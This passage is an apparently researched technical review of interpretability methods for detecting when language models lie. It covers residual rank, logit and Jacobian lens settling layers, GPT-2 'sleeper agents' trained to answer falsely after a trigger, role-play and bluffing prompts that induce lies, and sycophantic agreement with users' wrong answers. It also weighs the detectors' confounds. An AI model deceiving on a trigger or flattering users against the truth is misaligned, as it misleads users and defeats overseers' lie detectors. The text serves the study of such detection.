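The table's first rival explanation, that the answer is simply wrong, is hard to test within one model. The model either has the right answer to a question or it doesn't, so its lies and honest errors come from different questions. Nyoma addressed this by training two models to give the same false answers.

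The first model, a "sleeper agent", learned to answer questions correctly unless a trigger came first, in which case it answered falsely. The second, a "naive liar", learned only the false answers. Both models give false answers, but only the sleeper agent's are meant to conflict with something it has learned. Nyoma used two sizes of GPT-2, with 25 facts for training and 20 others for testing.

The measure of conflict is residual rank. A run on n tokens produces n vectors at each layer, which form a matrix H. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, breaks this matrix into separate patterns and gives each one a size, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on. Residual rank is the share of the total that lies outside the k largest patterns:

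RR(H, k) = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …), with k = 8

Nyoma averages this over the layers. A high value means that eight patterns summarize the vectors poorly. Nyoma interprets it as a sign of competing content, such as a truth and a lie.

| Model | Sleeper without trigger (true) | Sleeper with trigger (false) | Naive liar (false) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 |
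| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 |

Residual rank was 2.1 to 2.3 times as high in the sleeper's lies as in the naive liar's errors. Nyoma also applied the logit lens to the upper layers and counted how many different tokens ranked first. The count was higher for the sleeper's lies. On GPT-2 small, it separated them from the sleeper's true answers with an AUROC of 0.92 and from the naive liar's errors with an AUROC of 0.97. This part of the study comes closest to testing whether the model settles on its answer later when it lies.

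Nyoma then tested three chat models without training them. In the lying runs, the model got a role-play prompt that described the true answer as wrong in this story and instructed it to stay in character. In the truthful runs, it got a short, direct question. Nyoma counted only facts for which the model could give the true answer but gave a false one in the lying run. Residual rank was higher for the lie on all 18 of these facts for Qwen2.5-1.5B, all 40 for Qwen2.5-7B and all 34 for Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. On average, it was 1.41 times as high for the lie in both Qwen models and 2.58 times as high in Phi-3-mini.

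### How well Rift's controls work

The GPT-2 results show that being wrong does not raise residual rank by itself, since the naive liar scored about the same as the sleeper did when telling the truth. They don't show that conflict raises it, because only the lying prompts contained the trigger, and the trigger itself may have raised the rank.

Length alone could have a large effect on residual rank when prompts are this short. A matrix with n rows has at most n singular values, so residual rank is zero for any prompt of eight tokens or fewer. The code on the project's page, Harmonic Labs' *Rift* (2026), does not adjust for this. In Nyoma's format, "What is the capital of France?" takes about 11 tokens, which leaves three singular values outside the top eight. Suppose these three are equal and each extra token adds another of the same size without changing the top eight. Four more tokens would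 then raise residual rank from 0.076 to 0.16, close to the 0.165 that Nyoma measured with the trigger. Real singular values are less regular, but the length added by a short trigger could plausibly account for most of the difference.

The trigger also did not always produce a lie. In a later experiment with GPT-2 small, the sleeper answered an average of 7.7 of the 20 test questions correctly with the trigger present. Nyoma doesn't mention removing these correct answers from the residual-rank averages, so the figures for lies may include a good number of true answers.

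Comparing two separately trained models adds another problem. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, found that a common fine-tuning method changes a model's internal states in a way that classifiers could detect almost perfectly from the first layer, whatever the training data contained. Some of the difference between the sleeper and the naive liar could come from this effect.

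It's also uncertain what either model had learned. Training on a few wrong answers may not erase what GPT-2 had already learned, so the naive liar might still have had some of the right ones available. The sleeper might have learned to produce a wrong answer after the trigger without using the right one. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A better control would be a second sleeper whose trigger switches it to another true answer, such as the country's continent instead of its capital. That model would also have a trigger and two competing answers, but both answers would be true.

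The chat models avoid the problems of separate training, but all their lies in this test came from one role-play template, which could itself have caused the differences. The very small p-values do not rule this out. When every pair differs in the same direction, whatever the cause, the test Nyoma used gives its smallest possible p-value, about 1/2ⁿ for n pairs. For Phi-3's 34 facts, that is 6 × 10⁻¹¹. The same concern applies to a probe that Nyoma trained on lies about geography and tested on science and history, since it may have learned to recognize the template.

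Uncertainty accounts for part of the effect in the smallest model. In an unpaired comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B, hallucinations had an average residual rank of 0.208, compared with 0.176 for honest answers. On the larger Qwen model, lies scored clearly higher than hallucinations (0.279 compared with 0.227), and on Phi-3 the two groups did not overlap. Nyoma concludes that uncertainty confounds the comparison less as models become more capable. But the hallucinations probably came from plain questions, so the perfect separation on Phi-3 could also reflect the difference between role-play and plain prompts.

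Nyoma tested the effect of prompt length with 20 geography facts on Qwen2.5-1.5B. When Nyoma padded the truthful prompts with repeated "Note:" tokens to match the length of the lying prompts, the truthful prompts' residual rank rose from 0.160 to 0.179. The lying prompts had a residual rank of 0.238 and still scored higher on every fact. Nyoma concludes that this rules out length as the explanation, although the padding closed about a quarter of the gap.

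Repeated filler matches the length of a role-play prompt but not its variety, and variety should affect residual rank. In *Does Representation Matter?*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia-410M, a small research model, with a closely related measure that uses the squares of the same singular values. As they replaced more of a prompt with copies of one token, the measure fell in the middle layers. When they used random tokens instead, it rose, most of all in the early layers. A row of identical "Note:" tokens is therefore likely to add less to residual rank than the same number of words about a fictional story. A fairer truthful prompt would use the same role-play text and have the character give the right answer.

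Filler can itself disturb a model. When Nyoma used it to match prompt lengths in another experiment, the AUROC on Phi-3 of a probe trained on Qwen fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma could not tell whether length had caused the earlier result or the filler had distorted the new one. The length test for residual rank did not include Phi-3, which has the largest gap in that measure between lies and truths.

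The best control in *Rift* is a bluffing game. In one version, the model has to invent a lie and make the user believe it to win. In the other, it helps a teammate by telling the truth. The two prompts are close in length and both describe a game. Lies still had higher residual rank on all 24 usable facts for Qwen2.5-7B and all 11 for Phi-3. This is better evidence than the role-play test because prompt length and the game setting are less likely to explain the result. However, the model has many possible lies to choose from when it bluffs and only one answer to give when it tells the truth. In a closer match, the model would help its teammate by naming any Australian city except the capital.

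These results do not show that the truth is present and then suppressed. Using the logit lens, Nyoma recovered the true answer from GPT-2's intermediate layers in only 5 to 15% of cases, and attributes the low rate to the lens not decoding those layers cleanly. Running the same search on the sleeper's truthful answers would show how often the lens finds the right answer in the intermediate layers when the model is about to give it.

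## Measuring how late an answer settles

A lens gives one prediction per layer, so one run of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces 32 probability distributions at the read position. Four measures make these distributions easier to compare. In the formulas, p_l is the lens prediction after layer l, p_final is the model's own prediction after the last layer, and y is the token the model outputs.

| Measure | Calculation | If the answer forms late |
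| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the final token | p_l(y) | Stays low for longer |
| Entropy | −Σ p_l(t) log p_l(t) | Usually stays high for longer |
| KL divergence from the final layer | Σ p_final(t) log [p_final(t) / p_l(t)] | Stays high for longer |
| Settling layer | First layer from which y ranks first in every layer | Is a higher number |

The settling layer is the easiest to average and test because it is a single number per run, but one stray layer can change it a lot. If "Melbourne" leads from layer 20 onward except at layer 29, where "Sydney" leads, the settling layer is 30 rather than 20. An alternative is to use a threshold, such as the first layer from which y keeps a probability of at least 0.5.

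Entropy doesn't depend on which token the model outputs. A layer that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 in a lying run has low entropy, although the model is about to output "Melbourne". The KL divergence at that layer is correctly high, but a single token can dominate it. If the final layer gives a token a probability of 0.9 and an early layer gives it one in a million, that token alone contributes more than 12 nats. Medians over many questions are therefore safer than means. Both entropy and KL divergence are in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

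### The 2024 experiment

Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs*, used the first three measures to look for signs that lying is harder for models than telling the truth, an idea they took from research on people. Their main model was Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model. They gave it unfinished statements from the Statements1000 dataset, each once with an instruction to tell the truth and once with an instruction to lie. They kept only the statements that the model completed correctly when told to be truthful and falsely when told to lie. They took the measurements at the last token before the completion, for example an "is" that the model followed with "Paris" in one run and "Rome" in the other.

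When the model told the truth, the probability of the final token rose earlier and ended higher, and entropy was lower from the middle layers onward. The KL divergence from the final layer started higher in the truthful runs but fell earlier and faster. Dombrowski and Corlouer concluded that the model converges on its answer sooner when it tells the truth.

The pattern looked much the same in two Llama chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and under other wordings of the instructions. It also held with the tuned lens in place of the logit lens, so representational drift is a less likely cause. The difference was larger for statements about cities and much smaller for FreebaseStatements, a set adapted from a quiz collection.

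The study was exploratory. It reported medians and quartiles without significance tests, and it covered only direct instructions to lie. The measures also depend on how the tokenizer splits an answer, and it can split two answers with the same meaning differently.

### Ten ways to be wrong

Dombrowski and Corlouer's own main objection is that there are many more ways to lie than to tell the truth, which they think accounts for most of the effect. They suggested testing questions with only two possible answers.

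Two made-up final predictions show how much difference this can make. In the truthful run, the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and ten other cities 0.01 each. In the lying run, it gives Canberra 0.1 and the same ten cities 0.09 each.

Truthful run: −0.9 ln 0.9 − 10 × 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.56 nats

Lying run: −10 × 0.09 ln 0.09 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 2.40 nats

Now add up the probabilities of all the wrong cities, so that only "true" and "false" remain. The split is 0.9 to 0.1 in both runs, only the other way round, and both have the same entropy:

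−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33 nats

The model tells the truth 90% of the time in the truthful run and lies 90% of the time in the lying run, so the choice between true and false adds the same entropy to both. The remaining entropy comes from the choice among ten equally likely wrong cities, which adds ln 10, or 2.30 nats, whenever the model answers falsely. False answers are 80 percentage points more common in the lying run, which produces the whole gap of 1.84 nats (0.8 × 2.30).

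"Canberra" is still the most likely token in this lying run, with a probability of 0.1 compared with 0.09 for each wrong city. A researcher who always takes the top token would therefore record a true answer and discard the question. Sampling from the distribution would instead produce a lie nine times out of ten.

The spread also explains why the KL curve can start higher for the truthful run. If an early layer gives every token the same probability, its KL divergence from the final prediction is the logarithm of the vocabulary size minus the entropy of the final prediction. With 32,000 tokens, that is 9.8 nats for the truthful run and 8.0 for the lying run. The truthful run starts further from its final prediction only because that prediction is sharper.

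A settling layer can shift for the same reason. Suppose the true answer gains probability in the truthful run as fast as all the false answers combined do in the lying run. Suppose also that Melbourne always has 60% of the wrong cities' combined probability, and the others share the rest.

| Layer | Combined probability of the kind of answer given (both runs) | Canberra, truthful run | Melbourne, lying run | Canberra, lying run |
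| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 24 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 28 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

Among these four layers, the true answer first reaches 0.5 at layer 20 and the lie at layer 28. We can also measure when each answer becomes the top token. In the truthful run, Canberra leads from layer 16, where Melbourne has 0.36. In the lying run, Melbourne leads from layer 24. By both measures, the lie seems to settle eight layers later than the true answer. This delay disappears if we group the wrong cities together, because both runs then pass 0.5 at layer 20.

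A threshold on KL divergence is less vulnerable. The two runs have identical KL curves as long as each wrong city keeps a fixed share of the wrong cities' total probability, as it does here. The curves differ if the model is still choosing which wrong city to name. Suppose a layer already has the final split between true and false but gives the ten wrong cities equal shares, while the final layer gives Melbourne 60% of their probability. That layer is 0.68 nats from the final prediction in the lying run and 0.08 nats in the truthful run. The lie would then really settle later, but because of the choice among wrong answers, just as the students took longer to lie once they had a second false color to choose from.

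The differences between the datasets fit this account. If the model gives the true answer, Canberra, a probability of only 0.6 and each of the ten others 0.04, the entropy of the truthful run rises to 1.59 nats and the gap shrinks from 1.84 to 0.80. Dombrowski and Corlouer suggest a similar reason for the weak result on FreebaseStatements, where the model succeeded less often at producing true answers.

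### Grouping the probabilities of a real model

Grouping takes some care because one answer can begin with several tokens. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probabilities of every first token that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and its first tokens had a total probability of about 0.50, including 0.244 for "Saint", 0.131 for "C" and 0.115 for "St". The top single token was "Mos", the start of "Moscow", with 0.312. A settling layer based on single tokens would not reflect that the right answer had the most support.

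This happens often enough to matter. When nine chat models from the Qwen and Llama families answered wrongly, they still gave the right answer a combined probability of at least 0.2 in between 16% and 47% of cases, and the share rose with model size. These errors were honest, but a run in which the model lies would need the same correction.

In about 80% of these cases, the model's first token matched the right answer, and the error came later. For example, the model wrote "Adam Levine" where the answer was "Adam Smith". A lens at the position before "Adam" can't distinguish those two answers, however the researcher groups the tokens.

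### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the 2024 measurements on newer models, or the two-answer version with a logit lens or tuned lens, though several studies have done partly similar work.

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, measured entropy at the output of three newer reasoning models, but not at earlier layers. They used 100 scenarios, each an ethically charged choice between two options. Compared with a neutral prompt, instructions to give false answers raised the average entropy per token by 0.16 to 0.23 nats in GPT-OSS-20B and by 0.04 to 0.08 in GLM-4.7-Flash, but lowered it by 0.06 to 0.14 in Qwen3-32B. Asad and colleagues conclude that the direction of the change depends on the model and is not a common sign of deception.

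Those averages cover whole responses, including hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, so a change in how the model writes could change them. The probabilities of the final-answer tokens are more relevant here. With only two answer options, these averaged about 0.97 in GPT-OSS and 0.94 in GLM whether or not the prompt asked for a false answer. In Qwen, they fell from 0.97 to between 0.77 and 0.85 when it did. However, the written reasoning may already have named the option, which would make the answer tokens easy to predict in every condition.

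Long and colleagues came closest to a two-answer test across layers by training a linear probe at each layer to predict whether the model would say "True" or "False". Accuracy peaked at around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B, and these layers were about the same under truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts. This is weaker evidence against a delay than it seems, because a model that obeys an instruction to lie always gives the opposite of the true answer. A probe trained on lying runs can therefore predict the model's answer by detecting whether the statement is true and reversing the label, even if the model has not yet worked out its false answer.

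Yang and colleagues also traced individual runs through the layers. Honest and lying runs started close together and began to diverge at around layer 9, where the average directions also start to rotate. The point of divergence doesn't show which run reaches its answer first.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* compares the Jacobian lens scores of only two words, "yes" and "no", which avoids the problem of having many possible lies.

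In this 2026 paper, models judged whether a customer was entitled to something. At the customer's question, the scores were similar under honest and deceptive framing, but at the first token of the decision, they were lower under deceptive framing in both models tested. The comparison is exploratory, and it compares positions in the text, so it doesn't show at which layer the answer settles.

### Wrong answers settle only slightly later

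If uncertainty alone makes answers settle late, a lie might settle late only because the model is uncertain. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, tested whether uncertainty has this effect, using the tuned lens on multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets. They used five models: Llama-3-8B, its instruct version, Vicuna-13B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct. They treated wrong answers as the uncertain ones and applied softmax only to the scores of the answer labels, such as A, B, C and D, to keep the number of possible answers fixed.

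On average, the probability of the chosen label jumped at about the same layers for right and wrong answers, although it stayed somewhat lower afterward for wrong ones. Settling layers were also distributed similarly. Kim and colleagues correlated the settling layer with whether the answer was wrong, and report that 80% of the correlations were below 0.3 and 97% were positive. The 85 values in their table give 68% and 95% instead, but both sets of figures indicate that wrong answers tend to settle slightly later.

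The link was weakest on BoolQ, which is the closest match to a two-answer test of lying because its questions are yes-or-no. When the questions came without a supporting passage, the five correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.16 and averaged about zero.

In three of the models, the gap between right and wrong answers tended to be larger on datasets where the model was more accurate, though in one of them the trend was not quite statistically significant. Kim and colleagues suggest that more competent models may adapt more to uncertainty, but the two larger models showed no clear trend. A simpler explanation is that when a model mostly guesses on a dataset, many of its right answers are lucky guesses, which should settle at the same layers as its wrong answers.

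Correlations this weak are of little use for judging a single answer. If half the answers are wrong and the settling layers follow two bell curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67, and the highest correlation in the table, 0.48, corresponds to 0.78. Lies could have a larger effect than errors, but detecting them is harder in practice than in an experiment, because there is usually no truthful run of the same question for comparison. Suppose every lie settled exactly one layer later than the truth, while settling layers varied between questions with a standard deviation of four layers. A paired experiment would find the delay every time, but a detector with only one run would have an AUROC of 0.57.

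The same result makes uncertainty a less convincing explanation for a large delay, at least when the options are fixed. It does not rule uncertainty out, because models can be confidently wrong and the tuned lens tends to predict the final answer early, which could hide a real gap.

*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an audio language model. It examines 73 clips for which the model answered correctly from the audio but incorrectly from its own written caption, which had omitted the decisive detail. The wrong concept became dominant before the output layer in 85% of cases, and within the first fifth of the model's depth in 59%, roughly where correct answers first appear.

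### Late settling as a measure of effort

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use late settling as a general measure of how hard a model is working. At each token, they apply the logit lens to every layer and compare the result with the final prediction using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q) / 2) − ½ H(p) − ½ H(q)

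Unlike KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and has an upper limit. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence from the final prediction is 0.5 or less. Chen and colleagues call a token deep-thinking if it settles in roughly the last 15% of the model's layers, which means layers 31 to 36 in GPT-OSS-120B. Their formula uses the lowest divergence so far, so a token counts as settled even if its prediction later moves away. If the prediction in a lying run briefly came close to the final answer and then moved away, the token would seem to settle too early.

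They tested eight variants of reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Responses with a larger share of deep-thinking tokens were more often correct, with an average correlation of 0.69, while longer responses were more often wrong (−0.59). They calculated each correlation from only five groups of responses, so single responses could vary far more than these figures suggest. When they replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with KL divergence, the correlation fell from 0.87 to −0.70 on one benchmark and from 0.90 to 0.41 on another.

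Chen and colleagues found that late settling goes with correct answers, whereas Kim and colleagues found it slightly more often with wrong ones. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues average over every token of a long solution, not just the answer. Words such as "and" and "is" often settle early, while results after an equals sign settle late. A response with more calculation and less commentary would therefore score higher whether or not it was correct, so a high score is not a sign of falsehood.

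The share of deep-thinking tokens also fell when Chen and colleagues set the same model to a higher reasoning level, although accuracy improved. They suggest that the model then does more of its work by writing and less within each token. Morales and colleagues found longer reasoning for lies, which suggests that a reasoning model might also shift work into writing when it lies. Its answer token could then settle as early as a truthful one.

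*Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar measure and concludes that too many tokens settle late for late settling to be informative on its own. Neither paper tests instructed lies, and the wrong answers in the study by Chen and colleagues are honest mistakes on hard problems. No published work appears to have applied the measure to lies.

Predictions can also change late because of an instruction that has nothing to do with falsehood. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a 28-layer model that had been told not to use a particular word. Under the logit lens, the word's probability stayed near zero through layer 21 whether or not the model obeyed, and differed between the two cases only in layers 22 to 27. When the model obeyed, the probability peaked at around layer 25 and then fell. An instruction to lie also forbids a particular answer,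 the true one, so a late change when a model lies could come from that ban alone.

### A test with two answers

A decisive test would start with questions that offer two fixed options, each beginning with a different token. At every layer, the researcher would add up the probabilities of all the forms of each option and calculate the share q of the answer that the model eventually gives:

q(l) = P_l(answer given) / [P_l(answer given) + P_l(other option)]

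With only two groups, q determines all four measures, so they no longer need separate interpretations. The researcher should also report the two options' combined probability, because it may be tiny in early layers, and q is then a comparison of two values that are mostly noise.

Matching the runs on final confidence matters even with two options. Suppose the log-odds of the answer, ln [q / (1 − q)], rise in a straight line from zero at layer 16 to their final value at layer 32, and that q ends at 0.99 in the truthful run and 0.80 in the lying run. The answer leads from layer 17 onward in both runs. But with a threshold of 0.75, the truthful run settles at layer 20 and the lying run at layer 29, a nine-layer gap that comes entirely from the difference in final confidence.

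One solution is to compare only runs whose final values of q are close, say within 0.02. Setting only a minimum is not enough, because runs above it can still differ widely. Yeom and colleagues compared 128 errors with 840 correct answers, all with a combined probability of at least 0.2 on the right answer. The most likely single form of that answer averaged 0.26 in the errors and 0.78 in the correct answers. The combined probability in the correct answers must therefore have averaged at least 0.78, so they probably had more support overall, not just less spread across forms.

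Another solution is to record the layer where the log-odds reach half their final value, which is layer 24 for both runs in the example. This keeps more of the data, but it assumes that the log-odds follow curves of the same shape for confident and less confident answers. The researcher can check that assumption on truthful runs alone by comparing questions the model answers with different levels of confidence.

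The test doesn't need a large dataset. If the paired difference in settling layer has a standard deviation of four layers, about 125 questions give an 80% chance of detecting an average delay of one layer at the usual 5% significance level. Finding enough questions that remain after both the knowledge filter and the matching will probably be harder.

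## Looking for the true answer behind a false one

A settling layer shows when a false answer takes the lead, but not which answer led before it. The usual account of human lying implies that the true answer did. The compute-then-replace hypothesis applies this account to a model: the model first works out the true answer, as it would in a truthful run, and later layers replace it with a false one. This is a stronger claim than that false answers settle later, which could happen without any other answer leading first.

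In a lying run about the capital of Australia, the hypothesis predicts that "Canberra" rises in the middle layers, at about the same layers as in the truthful run, and falls later as "Melbourne" rises. But a lens could show that pattern even if the model never replaces a true answer with a false one. The word "Australia" might make "Canberra" more likely regardless of the question, along with "Sydney" or "kangaroo". The lens might also be inaccurate in the middle layers, as in the two-number model. Or the instruction to lie might affect the model before it has picked any answer, in which case "Canberra" would never be the top answer.

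| Explanation | "Canberra" in the lying run | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model computes the true answer, then replaces it | Rises as in the truthful run, then falls | Compare the two runs layer by layer on the same questions |
| "Canberra" is only associated with the question | Rises along with other related words, then falls | Ask something else about Australia and see whether it still rises |
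| The lens misreads the middle layers | May rise and fall under one lens but not another | Use a second lens, and check whether changing the "Canberra" direction changes the output |
| The instruction steers the choice from the start | Never takes the lead | Check whether the instruction affects the answer before the model picks one |

### False examples in the prompt

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found an early case of a right answer that fades in the later layers. They gave models classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, with up to 40 worked examples in the prompt. The examples' labels were either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way, with every positive sentence labelled "negative", for example. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 wrongly labelled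 examples than with 40 correctly labelled ones. On tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples taught, so it was imitating them and not just getting confused.

Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to measure accuracy after each layer. Up to what they call the critical layer, accuracy was about the same with true and false examples. After it, accuracy rose with true examples and fell with false ones. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. With false examples, all 11 models were more accurate when the researchers took the prediction from an earlier layer instead of the last one.

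The early predictions were still often wrong. Over 14 datasets with false examples, GPT-J had an average accuracy of 47.7% after layer 16 and 37.4% after the last layer. With true examples, it reached 65.5%. Using the earlier layer therefore recovered only a little over a third of the accuracy lost to false examples. In GPT-NeoX, a larger model, using an earlier layer improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, which is within the margin of error.

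Attention heads in the later layers caused much of the drop. One toy dataset asked for the category of an object, and the false examples might label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport". When the model then reached "beet", some heads attended to the "sport" labels after the other vegetables and raised the score of "sport". Halawi and colleagues call these false induction heads and find them with a simple score:

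score = attention to the labels of same-category examples − attention to the labels of other examples / (number of labels − 1)

The researchers removed the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, by setting their outputs to zero. This closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples, and accuracy fell only slightly when the examples were true. Removing five random heads barely helped. Because the researchers chose the heads using only the toy dataset, the improvement on the 14 other datasets is good evidence that the heads copy false labels in general.

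Halawi and colleagues tested the objection that the model simply learns new names for the categories, with nothing about truth involved. When they replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" on one dataset, the early layers did no better than chance, so their advantage depended on the ordinary meaning of the labels. A more serious problem is that using the prediction from the critical layer also improved accuracy on most datasets when all the examples were correct. The later layers can therefore weaken a right answer even when nothing in the prompt is false.

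The experiment also differs from lying because the false answer was already in the prompt for the heads to copy, whereas a model that names the wrong capital usually has to produce one without that help.

### Agreeing with a user's mistake

Models that give in to a user's wrong opinion offer a closer comparison, because the same model answers the same question correctly without the opinion. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, added statements such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. The researchers then applied the logit lens to two of them and converted the scores of the four options into a number from 0 to 1:

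decision score of option x = (score of x − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, runs with and without a user's opinion were similar through layer 10 and diverged at around layers 16 to 19. The model developed a preference for the correct answer without an opinion, but with one it moved toward the user's answer and never strongly preferred the correct one. Wang and colleagues describe this as overriding learned knowledge, but their curves better fit the explanation that the opinion keeps the correct answer from forming. The decision score is hard to interpret in early layers because it rescales even tiny differences to the full range. The first option gets a decision score of 1 whether the four options' original scores are 2.01, 2, 2 and 2 or 12, 2, 2 and 2.

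Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that the opinion comes first in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after a user gave an opinion. The logit lens showed all four options near 25% until layer 16 of the same Llama model. After that, the correct letter rose sharply in the run without an opinion, while the user's letter rose sharply in the run with one, without the correct letter leading first.

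To find out when the user's opinion began to affect the answer, the researchers copied the state at the last position from the run without an opinion into the run with one, a layer at a time, and checked whether the correct answer returned. In a control, the prompt contained no opinion, but the letters of the correct option and a wrong one were swapped. Copying had almost no effect before layer 17 in the control, but began to have one at around layer 12 when the prompt included an opinion. The opinion therefore reached the last position about five layers before the model picked a letter, and then influenced which one it picked. Linear probes could easily read the user's answer from the heads responsible, but not the correct answer.

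A similar mechanism appears when a prompt argues for a wrong answer. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the effect in a Llama 3 model to one attention head in layer 17, which copies whichever option it attends to. When persuasion worked, earlier heads that attend to keywords in the persuasive passage had shifted this head's attention, and its output jumped from the correct option to the false one. The model therefore selected the false option directly and did not overwrite a correct choice that the head had already made.

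One case looks more like suppression. When the user only asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting another answer, Chen, Ying and colleagues found that a different set of heads was involved. Several of these heads strongly encoded the correct answer, and replacing their outputs with those from before the question helped restore it. The researchers conclude that these heads suppress the correct answer. But the model had already written that answer in its previous turn, so the heads could have drawn it from the text. The result is evidence that a model can suppress an answer it has already given, but it doesn't show that a model computes and discards one within a single forward pass.

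These studies all used mainly multiple-choice questions, which limits what the lens can show. A model might recognize "helium" as correct while it reads the options and pick a letter only later, at the last position. A lens that compares letters would miss that recognition. The opinion heads also appeared in a test on quiz questions without options, but that test copied head outputs and did not follow the true answer through the layers.

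*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* argues that models detect the error, because the heads it links to both sycophancy and factual judgments signal that a statement is wrong. Disabling these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with false opinions from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy on factual statements (69% before, 70% after). This is consistent with the other results, because a model can detect that "Sydney" is wrong without producing "Canberra". The paper also used the logit lens on three models and found an excess in the middle layers that shrank from 127% in Gemma-2-2B to 0% in Llama-3.1-70B. So even if a true answer rises and falls in small models, it may not do so in larger ones.

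### False premises in Minerva-7B

In September 2026, Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, looked for the true answer directly. They studied Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained from scratch on Italian and English text, and gave it 25 false claims in five forms each:

| Form of the false claim | Wrong answers out of 25 |
| --- | --- |
| Presupposed by the question | 18 |
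| Supported by an appeal to consensus | 4 |
| Supported by an invented source | 3 |
| Stated as a premise | 3 |
| Suggested by a leading question | 1 |

Davide and Collovà conclude that a falsehood is much harder for the model to correct when the question presupposes it, as in "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The prompts in their appendix show that the questions are not the same in all five forms, although they say they are. Only six of the 25 presupposed questions ask for the true name, as in "Who painted Caravaggio's Mona Lisa?" The rest ask for something else, such as a population or a date. The difference could therefore come from what the model had to answer, not just from how the prompt stated the falsehood.

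For each of the 29 wrong answers, the researchers checked whether the true name was among the top ten tokens in any of layers 19 to 29. They compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and a linear probe they had trained on 64 other facts to distinguish false premises from true ones. They also tested the probe on 20 prompts with true premises.

| Method | Layers | Found in 29 wrong answers | False alarms on 20 true premises |
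| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacobian lens | 19–29 | 25 | Not reported |
| Logit lens | 19–29 | 21 | Not reported |
| Linear probe in the same range | 28 | 14 | 5 |
| Linear probe at its best layer | 10 | 18 | 4 |

The gap of 25 to 14 between the Jacobian lens and the probe in the same layers is statistically significant (p = 0.013), but the gaps between the Jacobian lens and the other two methods are not. More importantly, the lenses test for a particular name, such as "Paris", while the probe detects only that a premise is false. Davide and Collovà give no false-alarm rate for the lenses because a lens produces a ranking, not a yes-or-no decision. But their top-ten cutoff turns the ranking into a decision, so they could calculate a false-alarm rate by counting how often an equally relevant wrong name, such as "Lyon" or "Marseille", reaches the top ten.

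Without that check, association could explain many of the 25 cases. A question that mentions the capital of France is likely to make "Paris" rank highly, even if it asks for a population. The true name usually reached the top ten early, at a median of 16% of the model's depth. At the same depth, other painters' names also appeared for a question about the Mona Lisa. The true name ranked first in only 5 of the 29 cases, so in most of them the model had probably not settled on it.

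Davide and Collovà then tested what would happen if they removed the false name from the model's computation. For a direction v of length 1, the operation at each position and each of the 11 layers is

h ← h − (h · v) v

This leaves the rest of the state h unchanged. They applied it to the 25 wrong answers where the Jacobian lens had found the true name:

| Direction removed | Answers that changed | Answers corrected |
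| --- | --- | --- |
| False name | 22 | 11 |
| Random | 7 | 0 |
| Unrelated word | 3 | 0 |
| True name | 12 | 0 |
| Linear probe | 3 | 0 |

Two people judged the results without knowing whether the false name or the random direction had been removed. For the false name, they agreed in 84% of cases on whether the answer was now correct. Removing the false name also made 3 of the 25 answers worse. Four of the 11 corrections concern the same fact, that the kidneys and not the liver filter the blood, so the corrections cover eight facts. Removing the random direction corrected none, and a difference of eight facts is still unlikely to be due to chance.

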